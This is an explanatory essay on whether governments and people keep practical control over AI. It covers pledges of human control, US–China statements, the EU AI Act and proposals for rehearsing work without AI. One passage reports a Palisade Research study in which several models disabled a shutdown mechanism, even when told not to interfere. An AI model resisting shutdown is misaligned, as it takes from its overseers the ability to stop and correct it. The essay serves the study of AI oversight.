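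People also have to agree that they want control back. Britain had transferred trade policy and many other powers to what became the European Union, and a treaty gave it a clear right to leave. In June 2016, 52% of voters chose to leave. Leaving took until January 2020, after two general elections and three parliamentary defeats for the government's withdrawal deal. The civil service also had to recruit trade negotiators, because the country had not made its own trade agreements since 1973. The process was divisive, but it worked because the other members accepted Britain's right to go and British officials had continued to run most of the government. A country deciding whether to stop relying on an AI system would also have to worry that its competitors would keep theirs.

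Enforcement is the only step at which the AI itself has to resist. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave models simple tasks and a warning that the computer would soon shut down. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks, even when instructed not to interfere. One did so in up to 97% of runs. These were artificial tests, and engineers could still have switched off the machines. Switching off a system would be much harder if it also controlled the locks on the data centre, or if the police waited for its advice before acting.

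A handover could therefore become permanent even if the AI never resisted. People might keep the right to end it but find, at one of the earlier steps, that they no longer could.

### What governments have promised

On 30 November, the day of OpenAI's statement, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

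A promise of human control is, by itself, mainly a promise about formal authority. A government could keep it by having a minister sign every decision an AI system made. Disclosure and independent checks would do more for practical control, because they would help outsiders notice and judge problems. But Burnham's list doesn't directly include the ability to run essential services without AI, or to switch a system off without unacceptable consequences. The compact is also still only a proposal, and countries would have to agree on what "control" meant.

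American and Chinese leaders have made looser statements. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

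The word "involved" is weak because it covers both an officer who approves a target every few seconds from a list that an AI system produced and one who spends an hour checking a single target. Both have formal authority, but only the second is likely to have much practical control. The United States and China had been more specific in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in published statements that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That pledge concerns one rare and grave decision, so it is easier to keep than a promise about everything armies do. Even so, a president with ten minutes to respond to a warning would depend heavily on whatever system had analysed the radar data.

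A promise to protect practical control would have to say what people must remain able to do. Some industries already have rules like this. American grid operators must regularly test that the power stations they would use to restart the network after a total blackout can start without outside supply. A government could similarly require each ministry to work without AI for a week every year and publish how many of its usual decisions it made. That would go further than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to stop a system but not that anyone be able to do its work afterwards.

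Governments also need to know how far a handover has already gone. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, which helped run the o3 experiments, wants AI companies to tell the government how much of their own research and development they have automated. Such reports would cost little, but it would be harder to justify having people regularly practise working without AI. Ministers would have to explain why they were paying people to do, more slowly and perhaps slightly worse, work that AI already did well.
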